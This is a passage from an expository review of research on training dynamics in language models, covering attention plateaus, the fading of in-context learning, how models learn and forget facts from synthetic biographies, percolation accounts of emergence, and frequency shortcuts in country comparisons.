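Replacing the heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer of them recovered less, so the capability depended on several heads. In the string task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

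The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer once its heads attended to the right places. This is direct evidence that attention was limiting performance, but the later patterns may reflect more than a general ability to attend to the right places. Where a head in a high layer attends depends partly on what the layers below have computed. In the John and Mary task, the later pattern shifted attention from "John" to "Mary", which was the correct answer. Copying that pattern into the earlier checkpoint gives it the later checkpoint's selection of "Mary", which may depend on MLPs in lower layers.

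The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to measure the recovery, which probably makes the recovery look larger than it would on a new prompt. It focused on single prompts because models learned different examples of the same task at different times. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two string prompts shared an average of about six of their top 16 heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. But in one run they shared only two, so the mechanism for one prompt may not apply to the whole task.

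Binary search also assumes that a model never loses a capability after gaining it. The team reports checking this. If a model did pass from step 3,000 to step 10,000 and then fail until step 90,000, the search would test a checkpoint near step 70,000, find a failure and miss the earlier success.

### A task with a known attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues designed a sparse linear map task to study attention where the right pattern is known. Each sequence contains two states of 16 binary cells. The first state is random. Each cell of the second depends on three particular cells of the first, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A 16-row table lists the three cells that determine each output and stays the same throughout a run.

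The loss shows how many rows the model has learned. A sequence has 32 tokens, and the model predicts all of them except the first. The 15 remaining cells of the first state are random, so each costs ln 2 nats, however good the model is. The 16 cells of the second state cost the same until the model learns their rows. Dividing the total by 32, as the researchers do, gives:

- Before learning: (31/32) × ln 2 = 0.67 nats
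- Fall for each row learned: (1/32) × ln 2 = 0.022 nats
- Lowest possible loss: (15/32) × ln 2 = 0.325 nats

A plateau at 0.585 nats would mean the model had learned roughly four rows. Each row is a sparse parity, so its contribution to the loss should disappear in one step.

The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads fell in sudden jumps. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads that had spread their attention almost uniformly began to focus on the cells in a single row, and the loss on the output for that row dropped to zero. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

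When the team added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant cells per output instead of three, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the bonus the model learned the task in under 1,000. This is strong evidence about the task, but the result is unsurprising because finding the right cells is most of the problem and the bonus reveals them.

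Outputs that depended on about half the cells were the hardest to learn, perhaps because there are more possible patterns. There are 560 ways to pick three cells out of 16, but 12,870 ways to pick eight. With 32 cells in each state, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one cell or on all of them.

In a second task, each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous state, under a rule the model had to infer from context. The attention pattern stayed simple, but larger states made the plateau longer. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. An attention bonus for the correct cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every size. Changing the number of possible rules mostly did not change the plateau's length.

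More attention heads helped in both tasks, as long as each head was large enough for the task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. This might be why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but they also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, and extra layers made the sparse linear map harder to learn. The correct cells in these tasks also occupy fixed positions relative to the output, whereas an induction head has to locate its target from the content of the text. The team tested no language models with more than 410 million parameters, so it is unclear whether attention limits harder capabilities in larger ones.

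### In-context learning can fade

Some of the Markov chain models lost their ability to estimate from the context. In-context learning can fade in other tasks too, even while the training loss keeps falling. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models to label images of characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included a labelled example of the character to be labelled, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorise it.

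The team gave the characters new labels in the test contexts to see whether the model relied on the context or on memory. Models first learned to use the context, then gradually lost this ability as they came to rely on memory. Earlier experiments with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, too soon to see the decline. The decline occurred at every model depth tested. Having more characters to memorise slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

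*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced the change in a two-layer model. The model's final strategy was a mixture in which it remembered which label belonged to each character but still had to find that label in the context to copy it.

To locate the change, the team combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final one hardly affected their behaviour, except at the very start of training. The second-layer heads had therefore stayed much the same while in-context learning disappeared. The change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

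The two strategies also helped each other. When the data allowed only in-context learning, a model trained from scratch was stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had ended up with the mixed strategy. In-context learning may appear early because it shares parts with the strategy that later replaces it. When the researchers made the example in the context identical to the image the model was asked about, in-context learning lasted, both in the small model and in one with 12 layers.

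A binary search would miss in-context learning in a run where it had faded, because the final checkpoint would fail the test. Training on ordinary text may prevent this, since the text keeps introducing names and phrases that the model cannot have memorised. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training. They caution, however, that the mechanism behind a constant score may have changed.

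## Measuring how facts are learned, kept and lost

In the character-labelling experiments, memorised labels gradually displaced in-context learning. But a language model needs memory to answer many of the questions people ask it, such as where someone was born or which company makes a product. To find out when a model learns such facts, researchers need to know exactly which facts the training text contains. They also need to tell whether the model knows a fact or only remembers a sentence that states it.

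### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li popularised one solution in 2023, training models on short biographies of invented people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted it to follow learning over time in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Their program gives each person a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. It picks each value at random, independently of the others, so a model can't infer one fact from another. For each biography, it chooses a sentence template for each attribute, such as "[name] holds a degree in [major]", fills in the details and shuffles the six sentences.

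Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers use 20 in training and hold back five for testing, and the five differ from person to person. The model has therefore seen the wording of a test sentence, but never with that person's name. A model that has only memorised sentences about a person will probably fail the test. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so a model that has learned the fact can reach a loss of zero on the value.

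The wording has to vary in training too. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on similar biographies. With five biographies per person, the model gave the correct first token of an attribute about 95% of the time, in both training and test biographies. With one biography per person, it scored 96% on the training biographies but 15% on the test biographies.

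### The "no knowledge" baseline

A model that knows nothing about individuals can still learn how common each value is. Suppose half of all people studied statistics, a quarter law and a quarter music. The best a model can do for an unknown person is to use these shares as its probabilities. Its average loss is then the entropy of the distribution:

0.5 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 4 + 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.04 nats

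If the loss on test sentences is lower than this baseline, the model must have learned something about particular people. Zucchet and colleagues made all the values in a list equally likely, so the baseline for each attribute is the natural logarithm of the number of values in its list. This is 4.6 nats for 100 majors and 6.7 nats for 800 cities, and the average over all six attributes is about 6.8 nats.

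### Three phases

The main model was a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. It trained for 16,000 steps on 64,000 people, which works out at about 32 biographies per person. Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned the overall distribution of values, and its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss stayed at the baseline, with accuracy close to zero.
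3. The model began to link names to values, and the loss fell below the baseline.

The plateau in the second phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be because a model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that a value belongs to that person, and each person comes up less often in a larger population. The phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network.

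Zucchet and colleagues suspected that slow learning of attention patterns caused the plateau. In a trained model, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers retrieve facts about that person, and later heads move the requested fact to the position where the model predicts it. Until those later heads attend to the name, an error in predicting "statistics" hardly changes how the model processes the name, so the MLP layers get little useful training.

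To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns throughout training with those of one checkpoint. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau. Among patterns from within the plateau, later ones helped more. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained model's, probably because the heads at that stage attended to the words that reveal the type of attribute and little to the name.

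The reference model had trained on the same people, so its attention patterns may have contained some information about them. Using patterns from a model trained on other people would be a cleaner test. But another experiment suggests that the patterns carry over to new people. A model trained on one group of people after another learned later groups more easily, until the falling learning rate slowed it down.

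### Uneven data and a better schedule

If the model mainly needs repetition to develop its attention patterns, making a few people very common should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^−α, so that everyone is equally common when α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At α = 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people would have about 23,000 biographies in a run of 16,000 steps, and the least common about 10. Higher values of α lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

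After the plateau, uneven data becomes a disadvantage, because every person counts equally in the test and the model is slow to learn facts about people who rarely appear in the data. The best distribution was more uneven when training was short or the population was large, since the plateau then took up a larger share of the run.

A training schedule can avoid this trade-off. The researchers first trained the model on a subset of people, so that it would develop the attention patterns quickly, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the model reached 95% accuracy. To check that it hadn't benefited simply from seeing fewer people, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. That model learned 98% of those people's attributes, which is only 63% of the attributes of all 128,000. This is good evidence for the schedule on this task, although most of these comparisons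 used a single seed.

### Confident errors about strangers

For a person who never appeared in training, the best prediction is the overall distribution of values. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 such people and found that its loss rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau. The model began to give confident wrong answers about these unseen people at about the same time as it began to recall facts about the people in its training data.

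A loss above the baseline is a sign of overconfidence. If a model gives 80% of its probability to one of 100 majors at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is 6.1 nats, compared with 4.6 if it gives every major equal probability. The trained model was less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it, so its confidence could help to detect these errors.

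### Thresholds when biographies compete with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies with ordinary web text and found abrupt thresholds in how much models learned from the biographies. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn stayed near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. With the share of biographies fixed, accuracy also jumped from near zero to over 60% as model size increased. The loss showed similar thresholds, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

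Longer training hardly helped the smaller model when biographies made up 20% of the text, and it still knew almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Chan and colleagues found a similar threshold for learning a rule. Their small models learned to compare countries correctly when artificial comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, but not at 0.01%.

Gu and colleagues attribute the thresholds to competition for the model's limited capacity. Suppose the first unit of capacity used for web text lowers the total loss by 10, the second by 10/2, the third by 10/3 and so on, while each unit used for biographies lowers it by 3. A model with three units reaches the lowest loss by using them all for web text. A fourth unit used for web text would lower the loss by only 2.5, so it should go to biographies, as should further units until the model has stored every biographical fact. If biographies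 were half as common, each unit used for them would lower the loss by 1.5, so the first six units should go to web text.

The theory also predicts how common a fact must be for a model to learn it. If the reducible part of the loss on web text is proportional to M^−α, where M is the model's capacity, then:

lowest frequency learned ∝ 1 / M^(1+α)

In an experiment with biographies that appeared at varying frequencies, the rarity of the facts a model could learn grew with its size to the power of 1.15, reasonably close to the predicted 1.28. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. The theory describes the best possible use of capacity but does not explain how gradient descent finds it.

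Removing data can increase what a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up a small share of the training text. Keeping only 56% of the people, with biographies still making up the same share of the text, meant that each person appeared more often, and the model learned 40% of all the facts. When 62.5% of the people were kept, accuracy was near zero.

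### How new facts damage old ones

Models can also lose facts they have learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model only on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the eventual damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The team concluded that new facts mainly corrupt the associations stored in the MLP layers, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed and a small network without attention behaved in much the same way. By contrast, fine-tuning on people who had been rare in the original data caused no rapid collapse and raised accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%.

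The average loss can exaggerate forgetting. If a model gives the right major a probability of 0.9 for half the people and 0.0001 for the rest, its average loss is 4.7 nats. This is about the same as the loss of a model that has learned none of the majors, although half its answers may be right. Zucchet and colleagues found that some answers were still correct when the loss had returned to near the baseline.

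A model may still store a fact even when it answers wrongly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) attributes some apparent forgetting to a change in how the model handles the task, and reports that freezing the model's bottom layers reduces the problem. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They divided the possible values of each attribute into two halves and trained a transformer on facts about 2,000 people with values from the first half and 2,000 with values from the second. They then fine-tuned it on facts about 500 new people with values only from the second half.

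Accuracy on the first group of people collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new people. Because the first group never reappeared in training, the knowledge behind the recovery must have survived the collapse. Accuracy on the first group went into a slow, lasting decline only later.

The collapse happens because the inputs for different facts resemble one another, so learning one fact also changes how the model processes the others. At first, all the new facts require the same correction, towards values in the second half. In a simplified model with 128 new facts, this shared correction affected every fact with a weight of 1/2, while the correction specific to a new fact affected that fact with a weight of only 1/128. The model therefore learned the shared correction much faster.

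Suppose that, for an old fact, the model scores "Boston", which is in the first half of the cities, at 8 and every other city at 5. If fine-tuning adds 6 to every city in the second half, those cities score 11 and outrank Boston, but Boston still has the highest score in its own half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from their transformer's output, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

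The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the model's activations to a fixed size. Without it, the simplified model never recovered. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift leaves little room for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, its predictions depend on that information, so training reduces the shift.

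This mechanism may not fully explain the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, because they appear to have drawn the new people's values from the same lists as the old people's. When Palit and colleagues used new values from both halves, the model forgot slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

### Replaying old knowledge

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old data into the new training text. Wang and colleagues found that penalising changes to important weights slowed forgetting but didn't reduce how much was eventually lost, while replay preserved some of the old facts. Developers who don't have the original data can use a language model to generate a substitute.

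In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics. Penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning nearly eliminated forgetting. The penalty did not help a model with 6 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, which had no spare capacity and could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English.

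A model that performs well on general text may still have forgotten individual facts. Wang and colleagues trained a Pythia model on biographies of about 100,000 people, then on a mixture of 20,000 new ones and text the model had generated itself, which made up half of the mixture. With an established replay method, the model gave the correct first token for 21% of the old facts. This rose to 56% when the researchers generated the replay text by prompting the model with the parts of the new biographies that received the most attention. Replay may fail to preserve a fact because the model never generates it.

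### Interference between concepts

A concept usually involves several related facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", from a database of common knowledge and gave them invented names, so that a model had to learn, for example, that a creature with an unfamiliar name can run. They trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models on 3,075 such facts, using about 30 sentences for each, and then on biographies to make the models forget those facts. They tested the models with sentences built from new templates.

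For each concept, the team ranked the connections between parts of the model by estimated importance. They added connections to the concept's circuit, most important first, until the circuit preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on that concept. They then measured the circuit's density (the share of possible connections it contained) and three other properties, such as how much it depended on a few central parts.

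These measures rose during the first one and a half passes through the data and levelled off after about five. When training switched to biographies, they rose briefly and then declined. In GPT-2 Large, they had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.45 with how much the model learned about a concept, and 0.43 to 0.46 with how much it later forgot. For random circuits, the correlations were below 0.08 in absolute value.

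Yao and colleagues infer a trade-off, because the concepts that a model learned most strongly also lost the most. But part of this pattern follows from the definitions:

learning = score after concept training − initial score

forgetting = score after concept training − score after biographies

The measures of learning and forgetting both use the same score, so random noise in that score alone would make them correlate. The model can also lose more of a concept that it has learned well. The results show that circuit structure is related to learning, but they are weak evidence that strong learning makes a concept fragile.

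The evidence for interference is more direct. The team trained models on each concept together with the 100 most similar concepts, 100 of intermediate similarity, or the 100 least similar. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the correct answers.

| Model | Most similar | Intermediate | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
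| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models did worst when they learned similar concepts together. Similar concepts also had circuits that overlapped more, which may be why the concepts interfered with each other. Similarity might help with real words, however, because they give clues that invented names mostly lack. For example, a model that already knows about dogs can guess much about an unfamiliar breed.

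Training order mattered too. Training first on category relations, such as "a dog is an animal", raised later scores on synonyms and antonyms by 64% compared with training first on biographies. The percentage is hard to interpret because the scores are raw outputs with no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them would change the percentage but not the model's predictions. The biographies also lacked the invented names, so the model may have benefited simply from having seen those names before.

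### From invented facts to real ones

A model can often infer one real fact from another, which makes its knowledge harder to measure. Suppose half of the people in a dataset live in Paris and half in Cairo, but 90% of each company's staff live in the same city. The baseline loss for a person's city is 0.69 nats. A model that knows only where each person works can reach 0.33 nats, so it appears to know where people live. For real text, the baseline would have to include everything the model could infer from other facts, and nobody can calculate that.

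The long plateau probably matters most early in training, before a model has learned to retrieve facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a language model's pretraining data. The model learned them through many small gains, which faded unless the facts appeared again. This resembles the third phase of the biography experiments, although Zucchet and colleagues saw more severe forgetting, probably because their training data changed more abruptly.

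There is some direct evidence that thresholds apply to real facts. Gu and colleagues tested three families of language models on questions about Wikipedia subjects, using page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears in training text. Larger models generally gave reliable answers about less popular subjects than smaller models did. But facts in real text vary in frequency and difficulty, so a model may cross thresholds for individual facts while its total knowledge grows smoothly.

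In biography experiments, each attribute has only one correct value, whereas ordinary text often allows several continuations. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, calculated that a context with k equally likely continuations needs roughly k times as much capacity as a context with only one. Early learning is also about k times slower. Biography experiments may therefore underestimate the time and capacity that less definite knowledge requires.

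Models may recover old facts less often outside artificial data. Palit and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment on OLMo-2 1B, following 422 real facts that it already knew. When they trained it on invented people, its accuracy on these facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered, although removing one direction from each weight update restored most of them. This may be because the type of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. If so, regularities that help a model learn new facts can also prevent it from recalling old ones. However, the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

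## Varying the training data to find what sets the timing

In the biography experiments, making a few people more common shortened the plateau. The same method works for other capabilities. Researchers can keep the model and training procedure fixed, change one property of the data, and see whether the capability appears earlier, later or in a different order. If it does, the property affects the timing, which researchers cannot establish from the checkpoints of a single run.

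Changing only one property of the training data is hard. Suppose a researcher raises the share of sums that require carrying from 10% to 50%. If the total number of sums stays the same, the model sees fewer sums without a carry, and if the researcher adds sums instead, the run gets longer. Learning to carry also lowers the loss five times as much as before. The researcher can check for side effects by tracking something the change should not affect, such as when the model learns the units digit. If that timing shifts too, the change has probably affected training in general.

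### Calculating the shift in advance

For a very simple task, theory can predict how far the date will move. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave a model sequences of T random vectors with d components each. The correct output depended only on the last vector, so the model had to learn both where to attend and how to transform what it found there. Attention starts out uniform, which means the last vector initially contributes only 1/T of the model's input to the transformation. The team calculated how long the plateau should last if the relevant vector appears B times in each sequence:

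plateau length ∝ T√d / B

In simulations, the plateau grew with T to the power of 0.99 and d to the power of 0.49, and shrank with B to the power of 0.99.

Repeating a vector across sequences also shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector is the same in a share p of the sequences, the plateau should shrink by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 components and p = 0.5, this makes it about a quarter as long. The model quickly learns how to transform the repeated vector, so attending to the right position lowers the loss, and that attention then helps it learn the rest of the transformation. The plateau was shorter even on test data without repetition, although learning was slower in the long run.

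In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau also grew with T and d, but by different amounts. It scaled as T^0.80 and d^1.29, and these exponents changed with the optimiser and the architecture. A formula derived for one set-up may therefore predict whether learning will happen earlier or later in another, but not by how much.

### A structure that several tasks share

Most capabilities depend on more than finding one relevant input. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, designed an artificial language in which several tasks depend on the same underlying rules. They propose calling a capability emergent only if it meets three conditions as data, computing power or model size increases:

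1. Performance on a task that requires the capability improves nonlinearly.
2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and progress on the capability tracks the learning of that structure.

This definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires only a jump. For example, each of the 500 parity subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiment had its own jump, but learning one did not improve performance on the others. In the conference version, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) replaced "nonlinear" with "discontinuous" and "structure" with "regularities". The first change makes the definition stricter, since almost any learning curve is nonlinear.

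The language has a grammar that determines the order of the parts of speech and a graph that determines which words may occur together. In an English equivalent, a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone can't walk. The words are arbitrary symbols, so the model can learn these constraints only from the training sentences.

The main version had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Each entity was linked to a random 15% of the properties in its class, or 270 out of 1,800, and only these pairs appeared in training. To learn that the other properties in an entity's class were also valid for it, the model therefore had to work out which entities and properties belonged to the same class.

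Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks: generating sentences freely (80% of the data), putting scrambled sentences in order, and writing sentences that contained given words. Every step used 128 new sentences, so there was no fixed training set to memorise as there is in grokking. The model learned in three phases:

| Approximate start | What the model learned | What improved soon afterwards |
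|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | Grammar | The share of words in the right place when unscrambling |
| Step 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | Unscrambling and writing sentences with verbs that relate two entities |
| Step 10,000 | Which descriptive properties go with which entities | Unscrambling and writing descriptive sentences |

In the second phase, the share of generated sentences with a valid combination of subject, verb and object rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. The model got descriptive properties right only slightly more than 10% of the time, about what it would achieve by choosing among the ten classes at random. In the third phase, accuracy on descriptive properties rose more gradually, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and reached 30–35%.

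Lubana and colleagues take this score as evidence of generalisation, because they estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs would score about 15% at around step 10,000, and 20% at best. That estimate suits a test in which the researcher chooses the pairs, but in free generation the model chooses them, so a model that had memorised every training pair could score 100% by using only those.

In a separate, more convincing test, the team measured the probability the model gave to sentences with randomly chosen valid pairs, most of which never occurred in training. This probability was only slightly lower than for sentences with pairs from training. But once the model had learned the constraints, it gave a much lower probability to sentences that broke them.

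### Percolation

Lubana and colleagues used a model from physics to explain the timing of the third phase. Suppose the training text mentions a tall man, a walking man and a walking lawyer, but never a tall lawyer. These pairs form a chain, lawyer–walk–man–tall, from which a language model could infer that a lawyer can be tall. If only telephones ring in the text, no such chain connects "lawyer" to "ring".

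Percolation theory describes when such chains begin to connect most of a network. A network might start with a dot for every entity and every property, but no links. As random links appear between entities and properties, the dots at first form many tiny clusters. Beyond a critical number of links, the clusters merge rapidly, and one comes to contain a large share of the dots.

A short calculation gives the critical number. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the probability that any given entity and property are linked. A link that leads to a property leads on to about p|E| further entities, and each of those leads to about p|K| further properties. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by p²|E||K|. Below 1, the chains soon die out, and above 1 they keep growing. The threshold is therefore

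p_c ≈ √(1 / (|E||K|))

Multiplying the threshold fraction by the |E||K| possible links gives √(|E||K|) links at the threshold. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, this is about 4,025 links out of 16.2 million. Dividing the entities and properties into ten equal classes, each with its own large cluster, gives the same total.

If the number of links the model has learned is proportional to the number of training steps, the third phase should start at a step proportional to √|K|, where |K| is the number of descriptive properties. Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying |K| from 14,800 to 38,800, so the phase should start 62% later at the largest value than at the smallest. They divided the training steps by √|K| and checked whether the learning curves lined up.

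For free generation, the point at which accuracy on descriptive properties started to rise shifted roughly as predicted, and the same exponent of 0.5 fitted languages with 1,800 entities or only two classes. The model learned the grammar and the constraints on verbs at the same points in training as before, as expected if the change affected only descriptive properties.

Unscrambling did not follow the prediction. The time the model took to begin unscrambling descriptive sentences grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, or 1.4 with a different fitting method. With 1,800 entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suspect that unscrambling interacts with other mechanisms the model has to learn.

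The theory also predicts only how the start of the third phase shifts with the number of properties, not the step at which it occurs. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the model sees some 32 of these pairs per step and would encounter 4,025 links within about 130 steps. The third phase started nearly a hundred times later, possibly because the model must see each pair several times to learn it. If it needed to see each pair four times, as the team assumes in its memorisation estimate, it would reach the threshold at around step 7,000. But the starting step would then grow with roughly the 0.85 power of the number of properties, not the square root. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, which makes it hard to tell such exponents apart. Percolation is a plausible explanation for why the model starts to generalise at a certain point, but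 a match with one exponent over this range is limited evidence for it.

### Comparing two countries

Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on web text to which they had added comparisons of countries. These models allow a similar experiment with real facts. They had to complete sentences such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is".

Brazil, with 8.51 million square kilometres, is about 15 times as large as France, with 552,000. But OLMo-2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. Asking the question in both orders therefore separates the possible strategies:

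| Strategy | Answer for "France and Brazil" | Answer for "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent name | France | France |
| Choose the first name | France | Brazil |
| Choose the second name | Brazil | France |
| Choose the larger country | Brazil | Brazil |

At every checkpoint, the team fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices over all pairs:

p(first name) = σ(b + w_f × log frequency ratio + w_v × log area ratio)

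The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant b captures a preference for the first or second name, and the weights w_f and w_v show how strongly the choices follow frequency and area. With France first, the base-10 logarithms of the ratios are 0.50 for frequency and −1.19 for area. If w_f were 3 and the other two numbers zero, the model would choose France with a probability of 0.82. If only w_v were 3, the probability would be 0.03. If b were 2 and both weights zero, the model would choose whichever name came first 88% of the time. (The team also rescaled the ratios before fitting.)

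Chan and colleagues measured a strategy's importance by removing its term from the regression and recording how much less accurately the remaining terms predicted the model's choices. This can underestimate the importance of frequency and area, because the two ratios are correlated and either can partly replace the other. The method also shows only which strategy the model's answers resemble, and the model may arrive at them in some other way.

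### How much task data a rule needs

Chan and colleagues first varied the share of artificial comparisons while keeping the total amount of text fixed. They trained each model for two passes through about a billion tokens, or 7,560 steps, and used three random seeds per condition.

| Share of comparisons | Tokens of comparisons per pass | Strategies in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Frequency, position |
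| 0.01% | 100,000 | Frequency, position |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Frequency, position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The early frequency phase was almost identical in all four conditions, so the comparisons did not cause it. They did determine whether the model later learned the right answers, and with enough comparisons the model skipped the position phase.

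The threshold lies somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1% and applies only to runs of this length, since a model trained with 0.01% might have learned the task later. The conditions also differ in how many pairs of countries the training data includes. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% amounts to about 5,000 comparisons per pass, too few to cover most of the 23,220 pairs, while 0.1% gives about twice as many sentences as pairs. The threshold could therefore depend on the variety of comparisons as well as their share of the text. The team could test this by repeating a small set of pairs more often.

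### Evening out the frequencies

In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the share of comparisons at 0.1% but evened out how often each country appeared in the web text, the comparisons or both. The most common country originally appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Evening out both sources reduced that ratio to 11.

When the web text kept its natural distribution, the frequency phase was strong regardless of the distribution in the artificial comparisons. The phase was much weaker when the web text was even. When both sources were even, it almost disappeared, and the model learned the right answers earliest. The results were similar for comparisons of countries' economic output. For people's birth years, the distribution in the comparisons mattered more, perhaps because the web text mentioned most of these people too rarely to have much effect.

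This shows that uneven frequencies cause the frequency phase, as expected, since a model cannot favour common names when none are much more common than others. The reason the right answers came sooner is less clear. Removing the shortcut may have helped, but the even text also contained more about rare countries, from which the model may have learned more about their size. Chan and colleagues also point out that they had to select different passages to even out the mentions, which changed the subject matter too. Replacing the country names within the same passages would avoid that problem but make many of the sentences false.

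Some of the bias remained after the models had learned the task. Late in training, the models trained on text with natural frequencies were still more accurate when the larger country was also the one that appeared more often in the text.

### Templates and memorised pairs

The artificial sentences had exactly the same wording as the test questions, so the 163-million-parameter models may have learned to complete one template without being able to compare countries in any other context.

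In the run that held back 20% of the pairs, true area came to predict the model's answers on those pairs about as well as on the others. Memorising individual pairs can't explain that, but the model may still have learned a ranking from the comparisons. If it has seen that Canada is larger than Brazil and Brazil is larger than France, it can infer that Canada is larger than France without knowing any areas. Leaving out every comparison that involves certain countries would show whether the model can use what it has read about them in ordinary text. The team ran this check only with 1% comparisons, while the full sequence of three phases appeared only with 0.1%.

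### The same order in larger models

The OLMo-2 models trained without artificial comparisons, so they provide a test that doesn't depend on the template. Chan and colleagues examined 26 checkpoints for each of four model sizes, using three wordings of each question. On questions about country areas, all four models relied first on frequency and then on position. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to choose by area. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

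Accuracy alone would make this development hard to follow. Choosing the more frequent name is right more than half the time, while always choosing the same position is right exactly half the time if every pair appears in both orders. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 68% at step 4,000 to 53% at step 5,000. It was back up to 65% by the end of the first stage of training, although the regression showed no sign that the model was using area.

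The team then tested the largest model on nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the release years of films. Each comparison had two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important factor in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. The model was therefore probably choosing the more common name regardless of the question, rather than using frequency as a clue to size. Some phases were missing for some comparisons, but those that occurred mostly came in the same order.

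Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the smallest OLMo-2 model to see what happened before the first public checkpoint. By step 200, frequency was already the most important factor for seven of the nine comparisons. The true value mattered most for the other two, but they attribute this to noise because the model was still poor at both after full training.

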